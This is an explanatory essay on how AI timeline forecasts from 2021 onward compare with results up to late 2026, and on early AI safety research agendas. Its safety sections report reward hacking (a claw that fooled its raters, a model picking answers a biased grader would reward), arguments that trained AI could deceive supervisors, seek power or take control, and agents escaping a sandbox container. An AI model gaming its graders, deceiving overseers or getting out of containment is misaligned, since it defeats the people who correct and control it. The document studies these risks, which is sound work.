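In 2021 and 2022, several groups also predicted what AI would be able to do within a few years. Many of the dates they gave have now passed, so those predictions can be checked, whereas a forecast for 2050 may take decades to check.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016 and by then led a research group at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021. He recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

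The forecasters did worst on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system scored 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. They expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%, set by a model Google had announced. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, but the best system reached about 68%. Both results were at the far edge of what the forecasters had thought possible. They came closer on the other two benchmarks. AI improved slightly faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and slightly more slowly at recognising deliberately distorted images.

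The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% on MATH by 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly high. AI reached roughly that score in about a year instead of the four they had expected. The miss looked larger because Google happened to publish its result on the day the forecasts came due.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had put the chance of a higher score in 2026 at only about one in four. AI researchers would probably have done no better. When Steinhardt's team released the MATH problems, at least one person told them the set was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. In *AI forecasting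 two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he recalled that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress. A commenter on his first post thought the forecasters' real mistake was overconfidence, since they had results from only one or two models and should have allowed for a much wider range of scores.

Cotra counted such surprises among her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, though she put them near the bottom of the list. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability of arrival by 2030 at 15%.

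Much of the change came from a lower standard for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured models that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought models that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because they could help build the rest. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, automated researchers that sped up the field tenfold would shorten that to one year. She also thought developers could train models for this work on short tasks, without first getting them to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

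Another change corrected Cotra's estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which was too low by a factor of nearly ten. In the medium-horizon example above, this correction alone moves the date from 2044 to about 2041.

She acknowledged the pressures on her judgement. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late, and hardly anyone had told her they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said so. But a large revision would make her earlier view look foolish, which gave her a reason to revise too little.

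The revision made slow preparations look much riskier. A 15-year preparation begun in 2022 would be ready in 2037. Interpolating between Cotra's figures gives about an 18% chance that AI arrives before then under her 2020 forecast, and about a 39% chance under her 2022 forecast.

Researchers' forecasts as a group hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, despite six years of progress that included GPT-3. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated the survey that Grace's team had run in 2016, contacting 4,271 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Those who replied gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

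The last big set of forecasts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The 169 participants answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

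### After ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the 50% date for AI doing every task was 2047, 12 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date for automating every occupation was 2116, so the odd gap between tasks and jobs remained, at 69 years. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that larger language models could do much more, but that had barely affected the 2022 answers. Anyone could try ChatGPT and its stronger successor GPT-4, which may have persuaded more researchers than a paper did.

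Forecasters on Metaculus moved much further. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points to a chart in which their average forecast for AGI fell in five years from about 50 years away to about 5.

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the organisers could score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

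| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave four results an average probability of less than 10%, and all four happened. A single miss could be chance, since events with a 2.3% probability do sometimes happen. But the four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would have missed all of them. The specialists did better, but they also thought these results unlikely.

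Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so the superforecasters were not simply sceptical about new technology. The hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

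The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long-run dangers. So far, then, a good record on short-range questions is little help in deciding whose view of the risk to trust. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

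### A scenario for 2026

Kokotajlo tried something different from putting probabilities on test scores. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2021, he wrote a history of the next five years that was as realistic as he could make it. It can now be set beside what happened:

| Year | Kokotajlo's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots, which are fun but erratic. The models also handle images. | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. It handled only text until the following year. |
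| 2023 | The hype is enormous. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. | Investment and public interest surged. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models and train nothing much bigger. The hype fades. | The models released that year used little more compute than the largest of 2023. The hype kept growing. |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts. Developers gain more by letting models work longer on an answer than by making them bigger. | Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Models that work longer on an answer appeared in 2024. |
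| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work, and the stock market goes wild over AI companies. | Programmers use AI agents widely. Anthropic went public in November. |

The story is impressive for one written 15 months before ChatGPT, especially on chatbots, the cost of training and the turn towards longer working time. Where Kokotajlo got the timing wrong, he mostly expected developments later than they came, as with Diplomacy. His largest error was predicting that interest would fade in 2024. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but no such clear-cut split has happened.

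However, a forecast written as a story is easy to grade generously. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of the events in his scenario, and people remember it partly because it proved fairly accurate. Writers who got the same years wrong have fewer readers today.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, has a company automate all its programming in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

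Other forecasters made a similar mistake that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for that year. The respondents, who forecast AI as a hobby or for a living, had come to expect fast progress and overestimated it on some tests. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, they expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year and the result was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

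### How long a task AI can do

As developers train better models, scores on a benchmark approach 100% and no longer show which model is better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people needed. The "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. It does not measure how long the system itself can run. A system with a five-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take people five hours.

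The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and its growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, a rate of tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that such growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the newest kind of training took up a large share of spending on compute. METR's figures do not show a slowdown yet.

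Even forecasters who followed the measure closely have underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year and thought anything above 40 unlikely. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

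By November METR had a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on it. That is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March one, but the numbers are not strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks.

Cotra had good reason to doubt that anyone could measure it. METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its old test set contained only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could do 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also wondered whether very long horizons mean much. A team can split a year-long software project into many smaller jobs, though it can't usefully do that with an hour's debugging. If AI agents can split long projects the same way, a system that reliably completes two weeks' work might keep a project of almost any size moving. She thought this probably would not work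 fully, because people on a long project need a sense of the whole that a list of tasks doesn't capture.

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The statistician William Fithian examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than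 going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

A more serious doubt is whether the measure applies outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as though it showed that AI was about to replace much of the world's office work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

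METR has begun to test work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but still do worse on them than on programming. The ability to choose what to study may matter as much as the ability to write code in forecasting when AI will run a research programme.

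### AI that speeds up AI research

Since Cotra lowered her standard in 2022, many forecasts have depended on when AI will automate the research that produces better AI. In October 2026 METR examined how far this automation had progressed at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution and saw nothing that would clearly stop it from growing.

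Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also warns that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

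Kokotajlo and his colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. Kokotajlo had already moved his dates later after expecting in 2023 that AI would be able to replace nearly all remote workers by about 2027. At the start of 2026, his median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. He brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought.

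In November he and five colleagues estimated that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. All six now thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

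They supported this with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Those dates are less independent than they look. The METR report was the biggest single influence on the new forecast, which they wrote up in a hurry, inviting corrections. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they had also acknowledged a weakness in their earlier methods: nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automated programming, or whether any finite horizon would.

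Tom Davidson, who had estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 without looking at AI systems, drew a narrower conclusion from the same report. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he shifted strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described. Davidson thought a doubling of speed ruled out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress from the start. A shortage might still hold it back later if automated researchers produced more ideas than the company had computers to test.

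### Where opinion stands in late 2026

Most forecasters of 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI's test scores, and time horizons have since grown faster than their earlier trend. The date of transformative AI is still in dispute, because people disagree about how much those results imply. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a debate that runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates left mostly to people who expect present methods to fail. These are some of the views people held in 2026:

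| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March | AI as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual work | Median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
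| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as Ord reported in March | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The forecasts differ partly because each row describes a different event. An AI company could replace its researchers years before other employers replace their office workers. Ord also thinks that people with similar probability distributions often sound as if they disagree. Under his own forecast, one person could rightly talk about the next few years because AI might arrive then and would matter enormously, while another could rightly talk about the 2030s because AI is more likely to arrive then.

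Some of the strongest warnings don't include a median forecast. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A person could believe that and still put the chance of a takeover in that period below 50%.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are among the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories, which took about forty years. Benchmark results provide little evidence for or against this argument,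 because it is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratory. Kapoor told reporters in November that he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Electricity is a good comparison for hospitals, courts and most offices, but a poorer one for AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once and have strong reasons to reorganise around them. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already changed the pace of work there within about a year. The sceptics would then have to show that faster AI research does not quickly lead to dangerous systems, whatever happens in the wider economy.

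### Planning without a date

In an essay written before the METR report, Ord asks what people should do when informed forecasters disagree this much. In 2014 he had taken the survey medians as a sign that most of the risk lay decades away, and advised building up the movement before doing most of the specific research. He now plans for the whole range of dates. That requires hedging against early arrival with more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for AI that comes soon.

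Ord warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to hear that experts are unsure and pick whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think that possible. The second is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, which he expects to happen only when AI arrives, too late for anything except hasty measures.

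Ord also advises people who already work on AI safety and governance. He suspects that many of them are betting on an early date instead of hedging, and so neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation, which could do a great deal of good if AI comes late. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice*, published in 2020, because he feared that AGI was too close. He is now glad that he did, since many people working on the largest risks tell him it inspired them. He estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. Even if the book became worthless once such AI arrived, its expected value would fall by only a fifth.

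Projects that take longer to pay off are more likely to be too late, and how much more likely depends on the forecast. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, giving a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A project that pays off in January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, and one that pays off in January 2037 has 24%. To be worth choosing over equally costly work that helps immediately, the first would have to do about 2.7 times as much good if it arrived in time, and the second about four times as much. Ord thinks gains of that size are common enough, because projects that build on themselves can grow very large. For example, Giving What We Can, the charity pledge he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members.

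But Ord also notes that few people work on AI safety now, so an extra person is more useful today than later. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's old argument for attending to early dates, and Ord thinks it outweighs the risk of finishing late in some cases. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

Planning for late dates also affects which work is worth doing. If AI arrives in 2035, different politicians will be in power and different companies may lead the field. China may make far better chips, partly because American export controls gave it a reason to. Work tailored to the companies and laws of 2026 could be useless by then. Ord also fears that people who talk as if AI will certainly arrive in 2027 will lose influence if it doesn't, just when later dates begin to matter.

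The forecasts of November 2026 leave less time for slow work than the ones Ord used. If AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027, a book begun today will probably come out too late. But Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down, and they urged companies to pause and governments to agree on limits. If they did, projects that take five or ten years would have time to be useful.

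## Safety research: what was to be done early and what was done by 2026

People said more often of safety research than of the other two preparations that it would take decades, and they started on it first. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking for research on making AI safe and beneficial as well as capable. More than 8,000 people signed it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, described the work the letter called for and divided the computer science into four problems:

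- verification, or proving that a system has the properties its designers specified;
- validity, or making sure that a system with those properties does nothing unwanted;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or letting people correct a system once it is running.

Validity fails, for example, if designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container. It will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again.

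Russell and his co-authors gave no date for advanced AI. They argued that any non-negligible chance of it justified modest research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They thought few experts could be confident that the chance was negligible, and gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. This is a good argument for a small budget, but without an estimate of how long the research would take, it can't show that the work had to begin in 2015.

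A year later, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford turned to the learning systems that people were actually building. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explained five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
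- **Scalable oversight:** it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although nobody has time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The problems are harder than they look. A robot that loses points for any change to the room would also try to stop people from changing it. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would happen if the robot did nothing, but suddenly stopping is a bad idea for a robot carrying a heavy box. They could limit the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes it can choose between, but a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as one small choice. Such a limit might also lead the robot to smash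 a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

Amodei and his co-authors expected these problems to become more pressing because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, using AI in more complicated settings, and letting it act on its own. They avoided arguing from superintelligence because they thought it led to needless speculation. Their agenda therefore didn't depend on short timelines, and someone who agreed with Andrew Ng about the distant future could still work on it.

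*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made explicit the claim that safety work needs lead time. It listed four areas of work: making systems withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring them for hidden faults, giving them the right objectives, and using AI to reduce wider dangers such as cyberattacks. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers did not plan for safety or security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Faults in a solution can also take years to find. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before another mathematician found the error.

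The 75% figure comes from conventional engineering and may not apply well to AI. An aircraft's design stays much the same for decades, whereas AI companies train new models every few months and could change their methods each time. They have mostly kept the same method, though, training a large network first on text and then with reinforcement learning.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) connected these problems to the loss of human control. It argued that AGI trained by reward could learn to deceive its supervisors, keep pursuing unintended goals in new situations, and seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A small experiment shows how an unintended goal can arise. Researchers trained a program to collect keys and open boxes in a game where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, it kept collecting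 keys it had no use for. The paper suggested that AGI might arrive within decades and that far more capable systems might follow soon after, leaving little time to prepare in between.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* examined the most straightforward route she could see to transformative AI, in which a company trains one large model on many difficult tasks, such as writing software and novels, and rewards it according to people's judgements. She thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive in the following 15 to 30 years, and that this route would probably end with AI taking control unless developers took specific measures to prevent it.

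### Pleasing the grader

Much of this research concerns one weakness in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The system tries something, a grader scores the result, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when the high score was a mistake. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests, or another model trained to predict people's ratings.

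In a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people tried to teach a simulated claw to grasp a ball by rating videos of its attempts. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball. On screen this looked like grasping, so the raters gave it high scores.

The claw's program happened to find a movement that scored well, which did not require any knowledge of cameras or raters. A more capable system could work out what its grader will accept. In 2022, GPT-3 already had some of the knowledge needed to do this. When a prompt described a reviewer who believed in conspiracy theories and asked which answer about the first Moon landing would score well, the model chose the answer that people had never landed there.

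Penalizing an AI system whenever a supervisor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat more carefully instead of behaving well, and the supervisor may not be able to tell which has happened. The problem is worst for work that people can't easily check, which is also the work they would most like very capable AI to do.

### Research that has to be done in order

If solving this problem takes many steps that depend on one another, an early start is the only way to finish in time. Ord called this serial depth in 2014 and was unsure how much it mattered. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, thought in 2022 that it mattered more than almost anything else. In *A note about differential technological development*, he gives an example with invented numbers, in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of the total, 900 person-years divide into five-year projects that people can do in parallel.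 The other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join.

With 184 researchers, the side-by-side projects take five years and the four long lines of work take 25. The whole effort would still take 25 years if the number of researchers rose to 1,840. On these numbers, work that began when MIRI opened in 2000 would have finished in 2025, work that began with the open letter would finish in 2040, and work that began in 2022 would finish in 2047.

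Soares thought that many people could study the behaviour of existing models at once, but that theory was different because it depends on finding the right concepts. He saw cases in the history of mathematics and quantum physics where a new generation had to learn the previous generation's half-finished ideas before anyone found better ones. He also observed that talented newcomers to alignment tended to start their own research programmes instead of speeding up existing ones.

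A commenter objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering projects can absorb far more people, as rapid wartime advances show. The reply was that engineers need a well-specified problem, and nobody yet knew even in principle what aligning AGI would involve.

The record since 2015 partly supports both sides. Learning from human feedback went from simulated robots in 2017 to summaries of text in 2020 and to general assistants in 2022. Each step built on the one before, but the whole sequence took only five years. Researchers described reward hacking as a practical problem in 2016 and only ten years later measured how far a commercial model had come to act on its beliefs about its grader. They spent much of that decade waiting for models capable enough to have such beliefs, and more thought in 2016 would not have shortened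 the wait. Soares could answer that neither line of work has solved the problem, so nobody knows how long a complete solution takes. But his conclusion depends on the figure of 25 years, for which he had no data. If the longest line of work takes eight years, people who started in 2022 could finish in 2030.

The time it takes to train researchers is easier to estimate. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Five years later he was a professor at Berkeley and wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks, one of his doctoral students. A field that begins with a few dozen people needs several such rounds of training to become large, unless it can recruit researchers who already know machine learning. The AI safety field trained new researchers and also recruited experienced ones from machine learning.

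### What carried over from weaker systems

Soares also doubted that much of the existing research would be useful. He expected a "sharp left turn", his term for a stage at which an AI system becomes generally capable while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He thought this would probably break many of the properties that had made earlier systems safe, so researchers who had tested their methods only on those systems would be unprepared.

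Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI acknowledged a milder version of this risk in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They predicted a fairly continuous transition to AGI, but wrote that if there were large jumps or a change of method, most of what they had learned from current models might not be directly useful.

Nobody can yet check what will happen at a sharp left turn, but the safety ideas of 2015 and 2016 have already been tested by one large change in the systems researchers study, from game-playing programs and imaginary robots to language models.

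| Early idea | Proposed in | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving mathematically that a system meets its specification | 2015 | Useful for conventional software, but not how companies check language models |
| Sealed "containers" for AI that might misbehave | 2015 | Companies rely on them, and OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026 |
| Penalties for changing the environment | 2016 | Little used for language models, which know from their training text that people value their vases |
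| Reward hacking | 2015 and 2016 | Common in commercial models |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | 2016 | A central research problem, with AI helping the human supervisors |

The descriptions of problems have lasted better than the proposed solutions. This fits Ord's view that setting a direction early is worth more than specific research. It also weakens the claim that nothing learned from weak systems carries over, since the claw that fooled its raters in 2017 is still a good example of what goes wrong in 2026. For solutions, those who make that claim have the better case so far. A penalty that works on a cleaning robot is of little use for a model that writes code, and a method that works on today's models may be of just as little use for their successors.

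### Leaving the research to AI

In 2022, Leike argued that people could get around the long lead time by building an AI system that does alignment research better than they do and is aligned well enough for them to trust its help. They would not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, because that system could help align a more capable one, and so on. The first system would need only to match human experts in the relevant fields, and it could work without unrestricted internet access.

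The plan depends on research being much easier to check than to produce. OpenAI had some evidence that AI could help with the checking. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries of text, people found 50% more flaws in the summaries. The comments helped even when the summaries had been deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. But a summary is much easier to check than a theory of alignment.

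If the plan works, it greatly reduces the value of an early start. Suppose that from the beginning of 2027 AI speeds up each of Soares's 25-year lines of work tenfold. A line that began in 2015 would have 13 years of work left, which would take about 16 months. A line that began in 2027 would take two and a half years. Starting 12 years earlier would therefore bring the finish forward by only 14 months. Those months could still be decisive, because the same AI would be speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

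OpenAI itself raised the most serious objection, that any model good enough to speed up alignment research might be dangerous unless somebody had already aligned it. A commenter on LessWrong added that companies can judge capabilities research by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. If so, AI may automate capabilities research before safety research.

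In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike expected general progress in machine learning to make AI very good at designing and running experiments. He thought safety teams should work on automating the rest of the research, from choosing a direction to deciding what to try next. The models' failure to design useful new tests of AI for METR in November 2026 suggests that AI is still worse at this part.

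In July 2023 OpenAI backed the plan by promising a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to solve the main technical problems within four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which Leike said had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. The plan has continued without the team, since AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies, but the episode shows that a promise of later resources is a weak substitute for early work.

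Some people who like Leike's idea still want to do as much research as possible beforehand. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* called weak AI helpers a major reason for optimism, but thought that delegation could fail in many ways. The commenter rated human research as about equally important, partly because doing a task is a good way to learn how to automate it. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that the plan has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail. The proposal therefore reduces the value of early research but doesn't eliminate it. It also makes early research more urgent on how to find out whether an AI system is doing the work properly or only producing what its reviewers will approve.

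### How many people, and how much money

In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, about three quarters of them on technical research. It based the figure largely on staff numbers at relevant organisations and gave a range of 200 to 1,000. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese made a similar count by listing the organisations in the field and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. The total was about 1,100 full-time workers, of whom about 600 did technical research.

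The two counts are only roughly comparable. The hardest judgement in both is how many employees of AI companies to include, because the same person may work on making a model both safer and more useful. University researchers who work on the problem without using the word "safety" are also easy to miss. Even so, technical research appears to have about doubled in three years.

Data on spending are poorer. 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million was spent on AI safety in 2020. A few years earlier, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research proposals. The biggest employers of safety researchers are now AI companies, which do not usually publish separate safety budgets, so any total for the field today would be largely a guess.

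Six hundred people working for five years would do 3,000 person-years of work, more than three times what Soares's example requires for the projects that can be done in parallel. If Soares is right, the field now has enough people but too few years. If most of the work can instead be divided up, growth since 2022 has made up for much of the late start.

### The success of human feedback

The most widely used product of early safety research is learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict these choices, then used its predictions to grade the system's behavior. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 comparisons.

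By 2022 training on human feedback was OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it sold. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models by further training ordinary text predictors on people's ratings. This took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. People preferred the models' output to that of a model a hundred times larger without this training. The models sometimes stated falsehoods or failed to follow simple instructions, and OpenAI did not expect human feedback alone to be enough for AGI. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

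Critics within the safety community say that this work sped up the race to build advanced AI. A text predictor that rambles is hard to sell, but an assistant that answers questions attracted a hundred million users, heavy investment and hasty competition from Google. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Soares had rejected the defence he often heard, that such research advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He thought such research usually did more harm than good. In his example, if AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the work that people can do in parallel.

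Christiano defended his research in a January 2023 essay. He thought it had little effect on when advanced AI would arrive, since companies would soon have found this method or another way to make their models useful. He also thought that holding it back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated for longer what their models could do and then faced a more sudden change.

The comparison with a model a hundred times larger favours the critics, because it shows how much more useful the method made a model of a given size. It is much harder to say how many years this took off AI timelines. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the rapid expansion began well before ChatGPT. ChatGPT also brought public attention, new researchers and government interest, which the safety field had failed to attract in twenty years of argument. That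 is a large benefit if safety research lacks people, but not if it lacks time, as Soares argues.

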